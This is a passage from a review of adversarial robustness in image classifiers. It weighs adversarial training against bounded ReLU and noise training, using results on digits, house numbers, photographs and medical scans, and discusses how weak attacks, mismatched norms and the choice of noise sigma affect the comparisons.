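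A capped network can therefore end up with a different decision boundary, but its training doesn't reward it for keeping that boundary far from the images or discourage it from using non-robust features. In the chequerboard example, the texture predicts the class correctly in every training image, so using it helps a capped network as much as an uncapped one. The cap could limit how strongly the texture affects later layers, but an attack that reverses the texture lowers the sum, moving it away from the cap.

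This explanation fits the available evidence, in which bounded ReLU barely hindered the Carlini-Wagner attack and came last of the three defences in the 2019 test on scans. The explanation is still partly an inference, because none of the studies of shared boundaries, random noise or non-robust features included bounded ReLU.

### Weak tests, unequal tuning and matching noise

Adversarial training's lead is probably not a result of how researchers test it, because weak attacks have mostly made its rivals look more robust than they are, as FGSM did in the 2017 IBM comparison. Both *PRBench* and Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their results.

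A more plausible concern is that the test usually measures changes in the same norm as the training attack. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments this does not account for the result, because the adversarially trained network had trained against L-infinity changes and still had the greatest L2 distances to the nearest error. On handwritten digits, the concern was justified. Mądry and colleagues' network withstood small L-infinity changes partly by rounding pixels towards black or white, and this made it worse than an ordinary network in most kinds of noise:

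| Change to the digits | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Random black pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small distortions of shape | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Adversarial training shows a similar weakness in very strong noise on the digits in *PRBench*. With Gaussian noise of up to 0.45, a PGD-trained network kept 90.4% of its correct labels. A network trained on Laplace noise, which resembles Gaussian noise but has more extreme values, kept 99.5%.

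Noise training can also work better on photographs. On pictures of house numbers, Gaussian training kept 96.3% of correct labels under Gaussian noise of up to 0.12, compared with 95.5% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was 6 points higher. Adversarial training is therefore not always the better defence against noise, but in each of these exceptions the noise-trained network was tested on the same kind of noise it was trained on, or a similar kind.

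The choice of sigma can decide a close comparison. In the test with 15 corruptions, raising the maximum sigma from 0.1 to 0.4 moved noise training from just ahead of adversarial training to below ordinary training. The results of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also depended heavily on sigma. Studies that rank noise training second seldom report trying several values.

Unequal tuning does not always favour adversarial training. In the study by Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, the settings were chosen for ordinary training, yet adversarial training still did best under strong attacks on X-rays and ultrasound. Training on altered contrast, however, protected better against changes in contrast.

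Better tuning is unlikely to make noise training a strong defence against computed attacks, because noise-trained networks score near zero under AutoAttack. The ranking is much less certain for scanner noise and other changes in image quality. Mouton and colleagues did not train any network on the corruptions in their test, and they acknowledge that doing so could reduce the advantage of robust features.
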